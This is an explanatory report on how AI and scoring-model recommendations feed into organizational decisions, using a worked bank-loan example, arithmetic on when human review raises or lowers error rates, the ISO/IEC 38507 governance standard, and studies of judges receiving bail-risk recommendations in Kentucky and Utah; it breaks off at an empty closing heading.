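# How AI recommendations should enter an organization's decisions

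## What it means for an AI output to enter an organization's decision

An AI output enters an organization's decision when it reaches the people or software that will commit the organization to something, such as a loan, a diagnosis, a hire, or an investigation. In some organizations a person reads the output and then decides, while in others software applies it without human review. The governing body (the people accountable for the whole organization, such as a board of directors) should decide how much the output counts and how closely a person checks it. In practice, whoever designs the screen a loan officer sees makes many of these choices.

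Consumer lending is a convenient place to learn the vocabulary, because banks worked with scores long before anyone called them AI.

### One loan application

Suppose someone asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. (The figures for this applicant and this bank are invented.) The bank starts with data from the application form, such as income and time in the current job, and a credit bureau's records of past borrowing. Errors can arise even at this stage. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank supervisor's manual whose text dates from March 2007, describes lenders that fail to report a customer's credit limit to the bureau. A scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance as the limit, so the customer seems to be using most of the available credit and gets a lower score.

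The AI system uses the data to produce a prediction, which is an output that estimates a fact. In this case, it estimates a 12% probability that the applicant will default. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define a prediction in much the same way, as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. The bank can test whether such predictions are accurate by counting how many of the borrowers with a 12% prediction default.

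"Refuse", by contrast, is a recommendation, which proposes an action. Somebody had to choose a cut-off to get from 12% to "refuse". Albright (2025) calls this step a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

The arithmetic of a cut-off shows where the value judgement comes in. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default loses it 9. Lending to an applicant with default probability p then earns (1−p) × 1 on average and loses p × 9. These are equal at p = 1/10, so the bank refuses anyone above 10%, including this applicant. If a default loses only 4 units, the cut-off moves to 1/5 and the applicant gets the loan, even though neither the applicant nor the model's accuracy has changed. According to the FDIC, each bank sets its cut-offs to suit its own appetite for risk. This calculation also leaves out any harm a refusal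 does to the applicant, and data on past defaults can't settle whether the bank should count that.

A loan officer now reads the recommendation and decides. The decision commits the bank, but it need not follow the recommendation. The officer might offer a smaller loan, or override the recommendation and approve the full sum. The action comes afterward, when the bank pays out the money or sends the refusal letter. The gap between decision and action may last days or milliseconds, and someone can still stop the action during that time. If software applies the recommendation automatically, the officer no longer makes a decision. The European Commission says that recommendations applied automatically "become decisions".

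The last step is the appeal. A European Union directive on consumer credit gives applicants a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data in assessing their creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the loan decision (Mondaq, *Consumer Credit Directive II*). Member states have had to apply the rules since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ CCD II*, 2023).

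### Four arrangements

Organizations differ in how much of this chain they hand to the system. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, sets out four arrangements, ordered from least to most reliant on the algorithm. For the loan they look like this:

| Arrangement | What the loan officer sees | Who weighs the risk of default against the benefit of lending |
|---|---|---|
| No AI information | The application file | The officer, from a personal estimate of the risk |
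| Prediction only | The file and "12% risk of default" | The officer, case by case |
| Prediction plus recommendation | The file, "12% risk of default" and "refuse" | The bank, through its cut-off, unless the officer overrides |
| Automatic action | Nothing | The bank, through its cut-off |

Adding the word "refuse" to a screen that already shows 12% moves the weighing of risk and benefit from the officer to whoever set the cut-off, even though it can look like a change of layout. The officer may not know who set the cut-off or what harms they had in mind.

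A bank can also combine arrangements through case allocation, a rule that sends some cases to AI, some to people and some to both. The FDIC describes lenders that use two scores, each with its own cut-off. These lenders accept applicants who pass both and reject those who fail both. For applicants who pass only one, the lender must look at its past losses to decide which combinations of scores to accept.

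Another possible rule is based on the model's uncertainty. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare two versions for consumer credit: the bank can withhold an uncertain prediction, so that the officer decides unaided, or show it with a yellow warning flag. The researchers object to withholding because lenders tend to have thinner or noisier data on groups they used to turn away. Members of those groups would get uncertain predictions more often, so they would more often face a slower decision that depends more on which officer they get. The researchers prefer the flag on legal grounds and leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

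Uncertainty alone can't determine which files deserve a second look, because that also depends on the cut-off, and therefore on the same value judgement. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which peaks when both outcomes are equally likely. For a bank with a 10% cut-off, the close calls are applicants at 9% or 11%, where entropy is only about half its maximum. An applicant at 50% has the highest entropy, but the bank can easily refuse the application.

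### What people do once the system is running

Human review means that a person examines an individual AI output and can change the result. Oversight is the wider monitoring of the system and its use, and it includes work in which nobody reads individual files. In monitoring with intervention, a supervisor watches the stream of automatic decisions and can halt the system or pull out a case, while most applications go through unseen. In periodic review of results, someone regularly compares the defaults with the predictions, for example every quarter, and adjusts the model or the cut-off. The FDIC expects banks to do this for their scoring models, and to track how loans made by override turn out.

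Each form of involvement catches faults that the others miss. An officer who reads one file may notice that the income figure lacks a zero. Reviewers need many outcomes to see that the model has begun to overrate the risk of applicants in one region. If a credit bureau's data feed fails at noon, a supervisor who watches the refusal rate can stop the system that afternoon, whereas reviewers would find the failure in the quarterly review only after several thousand people had been refused.

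Case-by-case review can become a formality. An officer who has forty seconds per file and no authority to override the AI's recommendation performs only nominal review, because they have no real chance of changing the result.

Even with time and authority, reviewers go wrong in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output too readily or to miss what it fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers documented both forms of this bias in settings such as aviation, with automation that involved no AI. It also describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already held a more favourable view of AI. At the bank, an officer would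 show the first form by accepting a wrong "approve" recommendation, and the second by overlooking a forged payslip because the system raised no alarm.

Under-reliance is the opposite fault, in which the reviewer gives an AI output less weight than its accuracy warrants. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews experiments in which people discounted accurate recommendations, relied on inaccurate ones, and typically misjudged when to depart from the algorithm. Training such reviewers to trust the system more, or less, would not help much, because they have trouble telling good outputs from bad ones.

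### What review is for

Organizations usually have a person review an AI recommendation to make the decision more accurate. In lending, the benefit of a second look is less obvious because the outcome is in the future, and Sargeant and colleagues point out that the loan officer is no better placed than the model to know whether the applicant will repay. The officer can still check whether the data are right and whether the model can handle that kind of case.

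Review is more likely to improve a decision when the officer has information that the system lacks. *Managers versus Machines* (2022), a study of commercial loans, found that bank managers moved final credit ratings far from the scorecard's, partly for qualitative reasons such as how well the borrower's business was run. They also used a fair amount of idiosyncratic discretion. Yet simple machine-learning models could reproduce the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy, which suggests that much of the managers' knowledge was regular enough to put into the scorecard. The knowledge that only a reviewer can supply is probably about one-off circumstances, such as an applicant starting a new job on Monday or the bureau confusing two people with the same name.

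Accountability is a separate purpose of human review. A reviewer can provide it without improving any decision, because someone has to answer for a refusal. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, warns that opaque algorithms used without human involvement can leave gaps in accountability and make decisions harder for students and advisors to contest. Having a second AI system do the review does not close these gaps. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if a person is accountable, someone must also check the second system's verification, so a human reviewer with limited time still has to do the final check.

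Finally, the person affected may deserve a hearing, regardless of its effect on the error rate. This reason best explains why loan applicants should have a right to give the lender their view. A hearing requires someone who will listen and can change the result, but only for the applicants who ask for one.

These purposes require different designs. A bank that wants the missing facts has to give its officers time to phone applicants. If it wants accountability, it may be enough for a named manager to approve the cut-off and answer for a sample of the outcomes.

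### When review lowers the error rate, and when it raises it

Accuracy is the one purpose that lends itself to arithmetic. What follows is an illustration with chosen numbers. An AI system errs in a share e of cases. A reviewer examines every case, corrects a share c of the errors, and spoils a share s of the correct outputs by changing them. The errors that remain are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

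final error rate = e(1−c) + (1−e)s

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors (c) and introduces errors into 3% of its correct outputs (s). If the AI errs in 200 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 80 errors and introduces 24, which lowers the error rate from 20% to 14.4%. If the AI errs in only 50 of 1,000 cases, the same reviewer corrects 20 errors and introduces 28.5, which raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

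Review lowers the error rate only when reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil, that is, when ec > (1−e)s, or e > s/(s+c). With these numbers, the break-even error rate is 3/43, or about 7%. Below that rate, the organization gets fewer errors without review.

Measured values can be less favourable. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every flag had changed the result, review would have corrected more outputs than it spoiled only when the AI's error rate was above 18.5%. But the experts often recognized a bad output without changing their own rating, so flags are an imperfect measure of corrections.

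In the formula, automation bias appears as a low c and under-reliance as a high s. c and s tend to rise together, because a more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) therefore insists on measuring both, since a test that rewards only the errors caught will reward suspicion. It also gives a rule that a well-calibrated reviewer would follow. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer should change an output only if the evidence is at least (1−e)/e times as likely to turn up with a wrong output as with a correct one. At a 20% error rate that means 4 times as likely, and at 5% it means 19 times. A reviewer who followed this rule would not raise the error rate on average, since they would change nothing when the evidence was weak. In the 5% example, the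 reviewer does harm by continuing to override as freely as before the AI improved.

Treating c as constant is also generous because human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, so c may fall as the AI gets better. If it fell to 20%, the break-even would rise to 13%. The value of c also depends on the kind of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as leaving out a controlling precedent. A reviewer can check the citation against a database, but has to redo the research to find the missing precedent because nothing in the draft points to it. A loan summary that omits a second mortgage poses the same problem.

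All this assumes that the reviewer sees every case, which is often a mistake. Suppose the AI's 5% error rate is the average of a 2% rate on nine-tenths of the cases and a 32% rate on the remaining tenth, and the bank can tell which cases are in that tenth. If the same reviewer checks only those difficult cases, the overall error rate falls to about 3.9%. Review that would do harm if applied to every case can therefore help when limited to the difficult ones, provided the organization can reliably identify them.

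Whether review helps also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If M is the gain from correcting an error and F is the loss from spoiling a correct output, review reduces the total loss when ecM > (1−e)sF. In the earlier bank example, a default loses 9 units, and we can count turning away a borrower who would have repaid as a loss of 1 unit. Suppose the officer reviews 1,000 applications that the system would approve, 5% of which would end in default. Without review, the 50 defaults cost 450 units. With review, 30 defaults remain and the bank turns away 28.5 good borrowers, at a total cost of 298.5 units. Review raises the number of errors from 50 to 58.5 but cuts their total cost by about a third.

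For applications that the system would refuse, the costs are reversed. Approving a good borrower after all gains 1 unit and approving a defaulter loses 9, so with the same c and s the break-even rises to about 40%. The bank will have trouble finding out whether a given group of refusals falls above or below it because, as McKay explains, a lender sees its mistake when a loan goes bad but never learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid. McKay adds that this imbalance may make decision-makers harsher. Most applicants with a 12% risk of default would have repaid, so a refusal can follow the bank's policy and still turn away someone who would have repaid.

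An organization deciding whether to check AI output should also weigh the reviewer's time against the time lost to missed errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes this calculation for an AI model that checked financial briefs drafted by AI. According to the model's instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost 10 hours, so checking everything saved time only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The threshold is lower when missed errors lose more time or checks are quicker.

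If the bank keeps review for the sake of accountability or a hearing, the break-even no longer settles whether to have it, but the bank can still use it to work out how many errors review adds. In the 5% example, review adds 8.5 errors per 1,000 applications when the officer reviews every one. It should add far fewer when the officer sees only the applicants who appeal, who may bring facts that the system never had. Nominal review has no benefit, because with c and s both at zero, the error rate stays where the AI left it and the applicant gets no hearing. The file still records that a person decided.

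## ISO/IEC 38507: what the standard asks of a governing body

The directors of a bank will probably never see the screen on which a loan officer reads "12% risk of default" and "refuse", but they still have to answer for what the bank does with that output. *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), an international standard usually cited as ISO/IEC 38507, gives them guidance on how to do so. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard, and committees of national standards bodies develop their standards.

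### Who wrote it, and what it builds on

Two ISO/IEC subcommittees, SC 40 (IT service management and IT governance) and SC 42 (artificial intelligence), prepared the standard in a joint working group. It deals mostly with governance and explains machine learning only as far as a board member needs to govern its use. It is written mainly for governing bodies, but also for executives, consultants, public authorities and auditors, and it applies to organizations of every kind and size.

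ISO/IEC 38507 is non-binding guidance, according to OECD's *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. CSA Group approved the standard without modification as a National Standard of Canada, which gives it some standing there but does not make it law. ISO/IEC's catalogue still lists the first edition, from April 2022, as the published version.

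The standard extends ISO/IEC 38500, an older standard on information technology in general. According to *Governance of AI by organisations*, by the law firm CMS, failures such as the "Year 2000 problem" persuaded companies that computing was a matter for top leadership, and the first edition of ISO/IEC 38500 followed in 2008, with principles on responsibility, strategy, acquisition, performance, conformance and human behaviour. The 2015 edition gives the governing body three tasks: to evaluate the organization's current and possible uses of IT, to direct managers through strategies and policies, and to monitor whether they deliver. ISO/IEC 38507 keeps these tasks and addresses whether the arrangements for carrying them out still work once AI is involved.

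ISO/IEC published a new edition of the parent standard, *Governance of IT for the organization*, in 2024. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 38500*, a summary on a software-quality website, the new edition recognizes governance problems that AI raises and ties the governance of IT more closely to that of the whole organization. The AI standard still cites the 2015 edition by date, and under its own rule for dated references "only the edition cited applies". A board that wants to follow both standards should probably read the 2024 text anyway, and use the 2015 edition to look up the AI standard's references.

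### Accountability that "cannot be delegated"

The standard's central rule, in clause 4.1, is that the governing body is accountable for everything the organization does and that its accountability "cannot be delegated". Clause 4.3 extends this accountability to decisions the organization makes through AI.

The governing body can delegate many other decisions. ISO/IEC 38507 leaves the choice of a particular AI system to managers, who work within the governing body's guidance. At the bank, the board can let the head of lending pick a scoring model, set the cut-off and hire the officers who review the model's recommendations. If the model turns out badly, the head of lending answers to the board, but the board remains accountable to everyone else.

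ISO/IEC 38507 also asks governing bodies to take responsibility for the use of AI instead of attributing it to the system. It warns them against anthropomorphizing, which means crediting a system with thinking or judging beyond what helps people understand its role. For example, a director who believes that the system "judged" an applicant to be a poor risk may stop asking who chose the 10% cut-off.

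The governing body also remains accountable when it buys the system from a supplier, because the standard's definition of "use of AI" includes relationships with outside parties that provide it. This accountability lasts from purchase and testing, through changes in the system's environment, to decommissioning, when someone has to deal with the data and knowledge the system still contains. It would also cover directors' use of a language model to consult before they vote.

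Under ISO/IEC 38507, members of the governing body can have to answer for an organization's misdeeds when "inadequate diligence, care, guidance, training, oversight and enforcement" let problems arise. One mistaken refusal by the bank doesn't prove any of these failures, but a review process that gives officers forty seconds per file probably does, since somebody approved the staffing. The standard mentions penalties, removal from office and legal redress as possible consequences, but it is voluntary and can't impose them. Whether they follow depends on company law, the regulator and the shareholders.

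The governing body remains accountable even when the organization puts a reviewer between an AI recommendation and the customer. This matters because the reviewer is the obvious person to blame for a bad result, even one they had neither the time nor the authority to prevent. One can object that this accountability means little, since a director who answers for a million automated decisions a year knows nothing about any of them, but that was also true when a thousand clerks made the decisions.

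### From presenting options to executing them

Clause 5.1 contains the sentence most relevant to AI recommendations. An AI system could cross the boundary between "presenting options for action and executing the action itself" with no person involved, and according to the standard, this possibility should be "a major consideration for the governing body".

For the loan, crossing the boundary means going from a screen that shows "refuse" to software that sends the refusal letter. The technical change can be as small as an administrator ticking a box, while the model, the cut-off and the 12% stay the same. It may therefore look like a decision the board should leave to managers, along with the choice of system.

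The standard gives several reasons for thinking otherwise, though it doesn't combine them into one argument. AI differs from other information technology in that it can automate decisions, solve problems using data instead of rules written by people, and adapt as its surroundings change. Each of these differences weakens controls designed for people. ISO/IEC notes that existing controls may fail because they rely on assumptions that hold when delegating to a person but not when delegating to AI. For example, the bank's handbook might tell officers to refer anything odd to a supervisor. If AI replaces the officer, no one is there to notice that a file is odd and apply the rule. ISO/IEC also points to a growing gap between how fast learning systems change and how fast people can check the systems' compliance, and to new legal obligations that automated decisions can bring.

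So the small technical change removes a control, may add legal duties, and leaves the board as accountable as before, which seems reason enough to bring it to the board. The standard's wording also covers the *potential* to cross the boundary. On a natural reading, directors should ask before the bank buys the system whether it can execute its own recommendations and who in the organization can switch that on.

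The condition that no person is involved is the weak spot, because a bank can get around it on paper with nominal review. An officer who spends forty seconds on each file confirms 90 recommendations an hour, and an organization chart would still show a human between the option and the action. A board that asks only whether a person is involved will be told yes. It would learn more by asking how often officers change the result, and whether they catch errors that the bank has planted in the files to test them, as the EduPanel researchers did with teaching videos. A low rate of changes alone proves little, because careful officers with an accurate system would also make few changes.

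### Direction, oversight, evaluation and reporting

ISO/IEC 38507 lists four practices that a governing body should review, and strengthen where necessary, when the organization adopts AI. Three correspond roughly to the older tasks of directing, monitoring and evaluating. The fourth, reporting, was not a separate task.

Direction covers policy and strategy, codes of ethics, statements of values and the allocation of resources, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the bank's policy promises careful human review of every loan, but the budget pays for three officers to handle 1,000 applications a day. If each officer works seven hours, they have about 76 seconds per application, so the board has in effect decided on nominal review.

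The standard defines oversight as monitoring how people carry out the organization's policies and manage the related tasks, so that the organization can adapt when circumstances change. According to a note, this takes a "general understanding of a situation", so directors don't have to read loan files. But they must assess what the AI system is worth to the organization, compare it with the organization's risk appetite, and obtain assurance that somebody measures the results. The list includes "decision assurance", which presumably means some check that the decisions are sound.

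ISO/IEC defines risk appetite as the amount and type of risk that an organization is prepared to take on or keep. For a bank, the amount might be the share of loans it can afford to have default. Turning away people who would have repaid is a different type of risk, and a bank can be strict about one and relaxed about the other. ISO/IEC 38507 advises governing bodies to consider how they plan to use AI when they work out their risk appetite, and the organization should be willing to change or abort a project if necessary.

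Evaluation covers outcomes, threats and opportunities inside and outside the organization, and whether the governance mechanisms are effective and efficient. Human review is one of those mechanisms, so a board should ask what the reviewers add. It should also count the risks that AI removes. ISO/IEC's example is a system that helps people with repetitive tasks or with watching for rare anomalies, as security guards do. Checking the output of a very accurate AI system also means watching for rare anomalies, so the more accurate the system becomes, the more the reviewer's job resembles the work for which ISO/IEC suggests AI assistance.

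Reporting means showing stakeholders that the accountable people govern the use of AI effectively. Before reporting, the bank's board would need figures from its managers on how many recommendations officers reviewed and changed, how many planted errors they caught, and how many appeals succeeded. A governing body may need new skills to handle such figures. ISO/IEC suggests training members, reviewing the organization's use of AI more often, and setting up or strengthening subcommittees for risk, audit or ethics.

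CMS reports that the degree of oversight depends on the intended use, the type of AI, the potential benefit, the new risks and the stage of implementation, among other things. These factors are not weighted, so a board has to decide how much each one matters. At the bank, credit scoring would need much more oversight than a system that sorts incoming mail, because of its intended use. The stage of implementation could justify either more or less oversight. A pilot with 200 applicants can do little harm in total, but it is also when people know least about how the system behaves.

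The governing body's degree of oversight is separate from the amount of human review. For example, card-fraud software that blocks payments within milliseconds leaves no time for anyone to review a block before it takes effect, but the board may still want to hear about the software every month.

### A holiday instruction, from the board to the loan officer

ISO/IEC 38507 gives the example of a lending instruction, "defer credit repayment until after the holidays". A person would understand it well enough from the context, but an AI system needs a more precise instruction to execute it correctly. The standard does not develop the example further, but applying the instruction to the bank from the earlier examples, again with invented figures, shows where it goes wrong.

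In November the board decides that the bank should be generous to households over the holidays, at a cost of up to a million euros. This decision gives direction and states a modest risk appetite. Managers turn it into the instruction. A clerk who receives the instruction knows which holidays the bank means, guesses that it applies only to December's instalment, and asks a colleague about the rest.

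Before software can carry out the instruction, someone has to set the dates, define which customers qualify and decide whether interest keeps running. If 20,000 customers each owe 10,000 euros at 6% a year, a month's interest is 50 euros per customer, or a million euros in total, which either the customers or the bank must pay. The board's budget implies that the bank should pay, but the instruction doesn't specify this. If no manager notices the omission, a programmer decides who pays by leaving a setting unchanged.

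Suppose one of these customers applies for a new loan in January. The payment record shows no instalment for December, so the scoring system treats it as a missed payment and estimates the risk of default at 12% instead of 8%. The cut-off is 10%, so the loan officer's screen shows "refuse", although nobody at the bank decided to penalize people for accepting its offer.

The officer can correct this only if the screen shows the missed payment as well as the score, the officer has heard of the holiday scheme, and the bank allows an override. It takes some luck for all three to hold. Suppose 400 such customers apply and the false arrears push all of them over the cut-off. If officers correct 40% of the errors, the rate assumed earlier for the bank's reviewer, 240 people are still refused, contrary to the bank's policy. A manager who notices that refusals of existing customers jumped in January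 can have the data corrected for everyone, including customers who have not applied yet.

The board had to make sure that someone translated the policy into exact rules and tested them before December, and that the January figures would reach someone able to act on them. It could leave the definition of "holidays" to others. CMS similarly describes the standard's approach as individual and collective accountability within an appropriate chain of responsibility. The loan officer is the last link in that chain here and had the least to do with the error.

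### Clause 6.3 and Annex A

ISO/IEC sells the full standard for 179 Swiss francs. The free preview ends a few lines into clause 5.2.1, on decision automation, with the example of a prediction that a part has a 97% probability of failing its quality requirements. The clauses on policy come later, so without buying the standard, people can read only the table of contents and other people's summaries of those clauses.

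Clause 6.3, "Governance of decision-making", takes up about a page in the clause on policies for the use of AI, between "Governance oversight of AI" and "Governance of data use". Its placement shows at least that ISO/IEC regards decision-making as a subject for policy in its own right, not just as a part of risk management or data protection, which have their own clauses. In an organization that uses AI recommendations, a policy on decision-making would naturally cover who may override them and which cases a person must see. The title doesn't indicate whether clause 6.3 lists those questions.

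CMS summarizes some of clause 6 by theme, so its points don't correspond exactly to 6.3. It says an organization should have policies to ensure that people use AI appropriately, that there is sufficient human oversight, and that users are properly trained and know how to raise concerns. It reports no figure or test for sufficient oversight. People should stay involved to some degree so that they can monitor and correct AI systems, which may also reveal bias in people's own decisions. CMS mentions an ethics review board as one body that might supervise this.

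Annex A, "Governance and organizational decision-making", is about four pages long. The contents list marks it as normative, which means that it is an integral part of the standard, whereas an informative annex only adds background. Clause 4.1 describes Annex A as an overview of the concepts of governance and organizational decision-making, with references to existing standards, "that shall be followed". In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and this is the only "shall" in the first four clauses. The sentence is ambiguous, though, because it could require the reader to follow either the concepts or the standards that the annex refers to.

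ISO/IEC 38507 cites, among other works, ISO/IEC 38500, a technical report on IT governance (ISO/IEC TR 38502), ISO 31000 on risk management and ISO 37000 on the governance of organizations. Clause 3 relies on ISO 37000 for its account of oversight. ISO 37000 describes good governance as decision-making based on the organization's ethos, culture, norms, practices, behaviours, structures and processes (ISO, 2021). This helps explain the trouble with the holiday instruction, because much of what guides a clerk's decisions is unwritten culture. CMS reports that ISO/IEC 38507 treats values as implicit in how staff behave. An organization that moves decisions from staff to software has to write more of this down, or keep people in the process who know it.

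### The neighbouring standards

ISO/IEC 38507 offers only guidance, so an organization cannot be certified against it. An organization that wants a certificate can use ISO/IEC 42001, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organization manages its AI. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that outside auditors can certify that an organization meets such requirements, much as they do for quality management, but cannot certify against guidance alone. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and evidence of adoption is still limited, according to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models.

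The two documents also address different people. ISO/IEC 42001 defines the governing body but places its leadership duties on top management, which must establish an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. A note refers readers to ISO/IEC 38507 for advice on writing that policy. In a small firm the governing body and top management may be the same people, but a large organization can limit its management system to one part of itself, and "top management" then means whoever runs that part. A bank could therefore obtain a certificate for its mortgage division based on what the head of mortgages does, and a reader of the certificate would learn little about the board.

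Detailed advice on human review may come from a third document, the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems, which is closer to the loan officer's work than to the board-level oversight in ISO/IEC 38507. It extends *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical specification that covers matters such as handing control from a system to a person. The draft went to a vote by national bodies in November 2025, but it was not on the August list of final drafts out for a vote (ISO, 2026).

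| Document | Main addressee | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 38500 | Governing bodies | Guidance on governing all IT | New edition in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | Governing bodies | Guidance on governing the use of AI | First edition, 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management | Requirements for an AI management system, open to certification | First edition, 2023; European standard since March 2026 |
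| ISO/IEC 42105 | Organizations of all types | Guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems | Draft of November 2025 |

Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without modification. It is also drafting a separate standard on human oversight that contains requirements as well as guidance, and BSI invited comments on the draft under the title *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. ISO/IEC's *Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* is at an earlier stage, with a working draft.

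### Duties without a measure?

Among its many duties under ISO/IEC 38507, the governing body must ensure adequate controls and appropriate oversight. The public clauses don't specify how many recommendations a person should review or how many errors the reviewer should catch, and CMS reports no such figures from the rest of the standard. LatticeFlow AI's *ISO/IEC 38507:2022*, an entry in a vendor's catalogue of AI frameworks, lists the standard with "0 Risks" and "0 Controls". Those zeros understate what the standard covers, since its table of contents shows a clause on sources of risk and another on controls, but they do suggest that a company looking for requirements to test found none it could use.

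ISO/IEC 38507 leaves the level of review to each organization's policy and risk appetite, with good reason, because it has to apply to both a hospital and a small charity. A single required level would also be wrong for many organizations, since the same reviewer can reduce errors when a system is poor and add them when it is good.

Risk appetite can in fact produce a level of review, if the board expresses it as a number. In the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, officers who check every file cut the defaults from 50 to 30 and turn away 28.5 good borrowers. If they check only a random share r, the bank can expect

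defaults = 50 − 20r, and good borrowers turned away = 28.5r

Suppose the board will accept no more than 40 defaults. Then r must be at least one half, so officers must check 500 applications, and about 14 good borrowers lose their loans. At 20 minutes per file, this takes 167 hours, which managers can budget for. If the board will accept only 25 defaults, r would have to be 1.25, which is impossible. These officers cannot meet that limit however many applications they review, so the bank needs a stricter cut-off, a better model or better reviewers. A board that also cares about good borrowers can set a second limit, but the two limits may conflict.

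So the reply works only if the board states its risk appetite in numbers and its managers measure the errors reviewers correct and the errors they introduce. The standard could have recommended both without prescribing a particular level, but its public clauses don't, and they cover measurement only in general terms. A board can write "appropriate human oversight" into its policy and believe in good faith that it has followed the guidance, while its managers still don't know how many officers to hire.

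ISO/IEC 42001 closes part of the gap. Organizations that adopt it must establish criteria for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable AI risks and keep records of what they do about those risks. An auditor can check that the criteria exist, but they need not include a number. On how much risk to accept, the standard refers readers to a guide to AI risk management and to ISO/IEC 38507, which refers the question back to the governing body and its risk appetite.

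ISO/IEC 38501-1, a general guide to putting IT governance into practice, was in its final vote until 9 September 2026, according to ISO. A second part, ISO/IEC's *Governance of IT implementation guidance*, is a draft scheme that organizations can use to assess their own IT governance or have auditors assess it. The scheme may help to show whether a board carries out its tasks, but the bank will still have to test whether its loan officers catch errors.

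## Bail courts in the United States: judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation

In American bail courts, researchers have measured what human review adds to an algorithm's recommendations. After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant before trial. The judge may require no money, require money bail, or, in some places, refuse release. Many courts give the judge an algorithm's prediction of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Some also give a recommendation, which the judge can override.

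The algorithms mostly add up points for facts such as earlier convictions, so they are more like a bank's credit scorecard than a language model. This difference matters little here because the studies are mainly about the judges.

### A recommendation without a new prediction

In the spring of 2011, Kentucky already used a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions to predict a defendant's risk. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The employee could also mention the risk level, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes.

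In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. There was no recommendation for those at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

The law's cut-off was far from the judges' own practice. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had been setting bail without money in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of 14, would have preserved existing practice. The legislature chose 14 in response to a growing number of people behind bars. That choice was a value judgement, like the bank's 10% cut-off for loans.

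### Separating the two effects

Albright uses about 131,000 cases and treats the high-risk ones as a comparison group, because anything else that changed for all defendants in June 2011 should affect them too. Relative to that group, decisions without money bail ("lenient" decisions) rose by about 15 percentage points in the low and moderate groups, from 31%, a raw increase of about 50%. Judges still demanded money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

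The raw figure overstates the effect of the recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges began receiving the prediction and the recommendation at the same time. To estimate how often judges already knew the risk level, Albright compares defendants just on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. After the law, those on the low side got lenient decisions 9.9 percentage points more often than those on the moderate side. Before the law, the gap was 7.9 points. If judges who know the label react to it the same way before and after the law, they must have known it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of cases before the law.

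The next step uses the boundary between 13 and 14 points, where the recommendation stops. After the law, the gap in lenient decisions there was 12.7 points. Part of it came from the label, and part from the fact that defendants just above the boundary more often had a felony conviction. Both were already present before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. The difference of 6.2 points is due to the recommendation, plus the label's effect in the 20% of cases where it was new. With L for the label's effect at this boundary:

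effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

Albright's estimates put L between 0 and 8.1 percentage points, so the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges made lenient decisions in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so the recommendation raises the rate of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%.

In a second, simpler check, Albright looks only at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero on the checklist, about 7% of cases. A judge on the telephone could tell at once that such a person was low risk, so the label gave the judge almost no new information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%. This is reassuring because the earlier calculation relies on less than three months of data from before the law, so its estimates are noisy.

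*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in four Utah counties, with results in the same direction. The trial compared judges' decisions with and without a risk tool's output, which included a recommendation. The figures imply that when the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it in about 20% of cases if they could not see the output and 28% if they could. Unlike the Kentucky study, this trial cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction, because judges saw both together.

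### Who takes the blame

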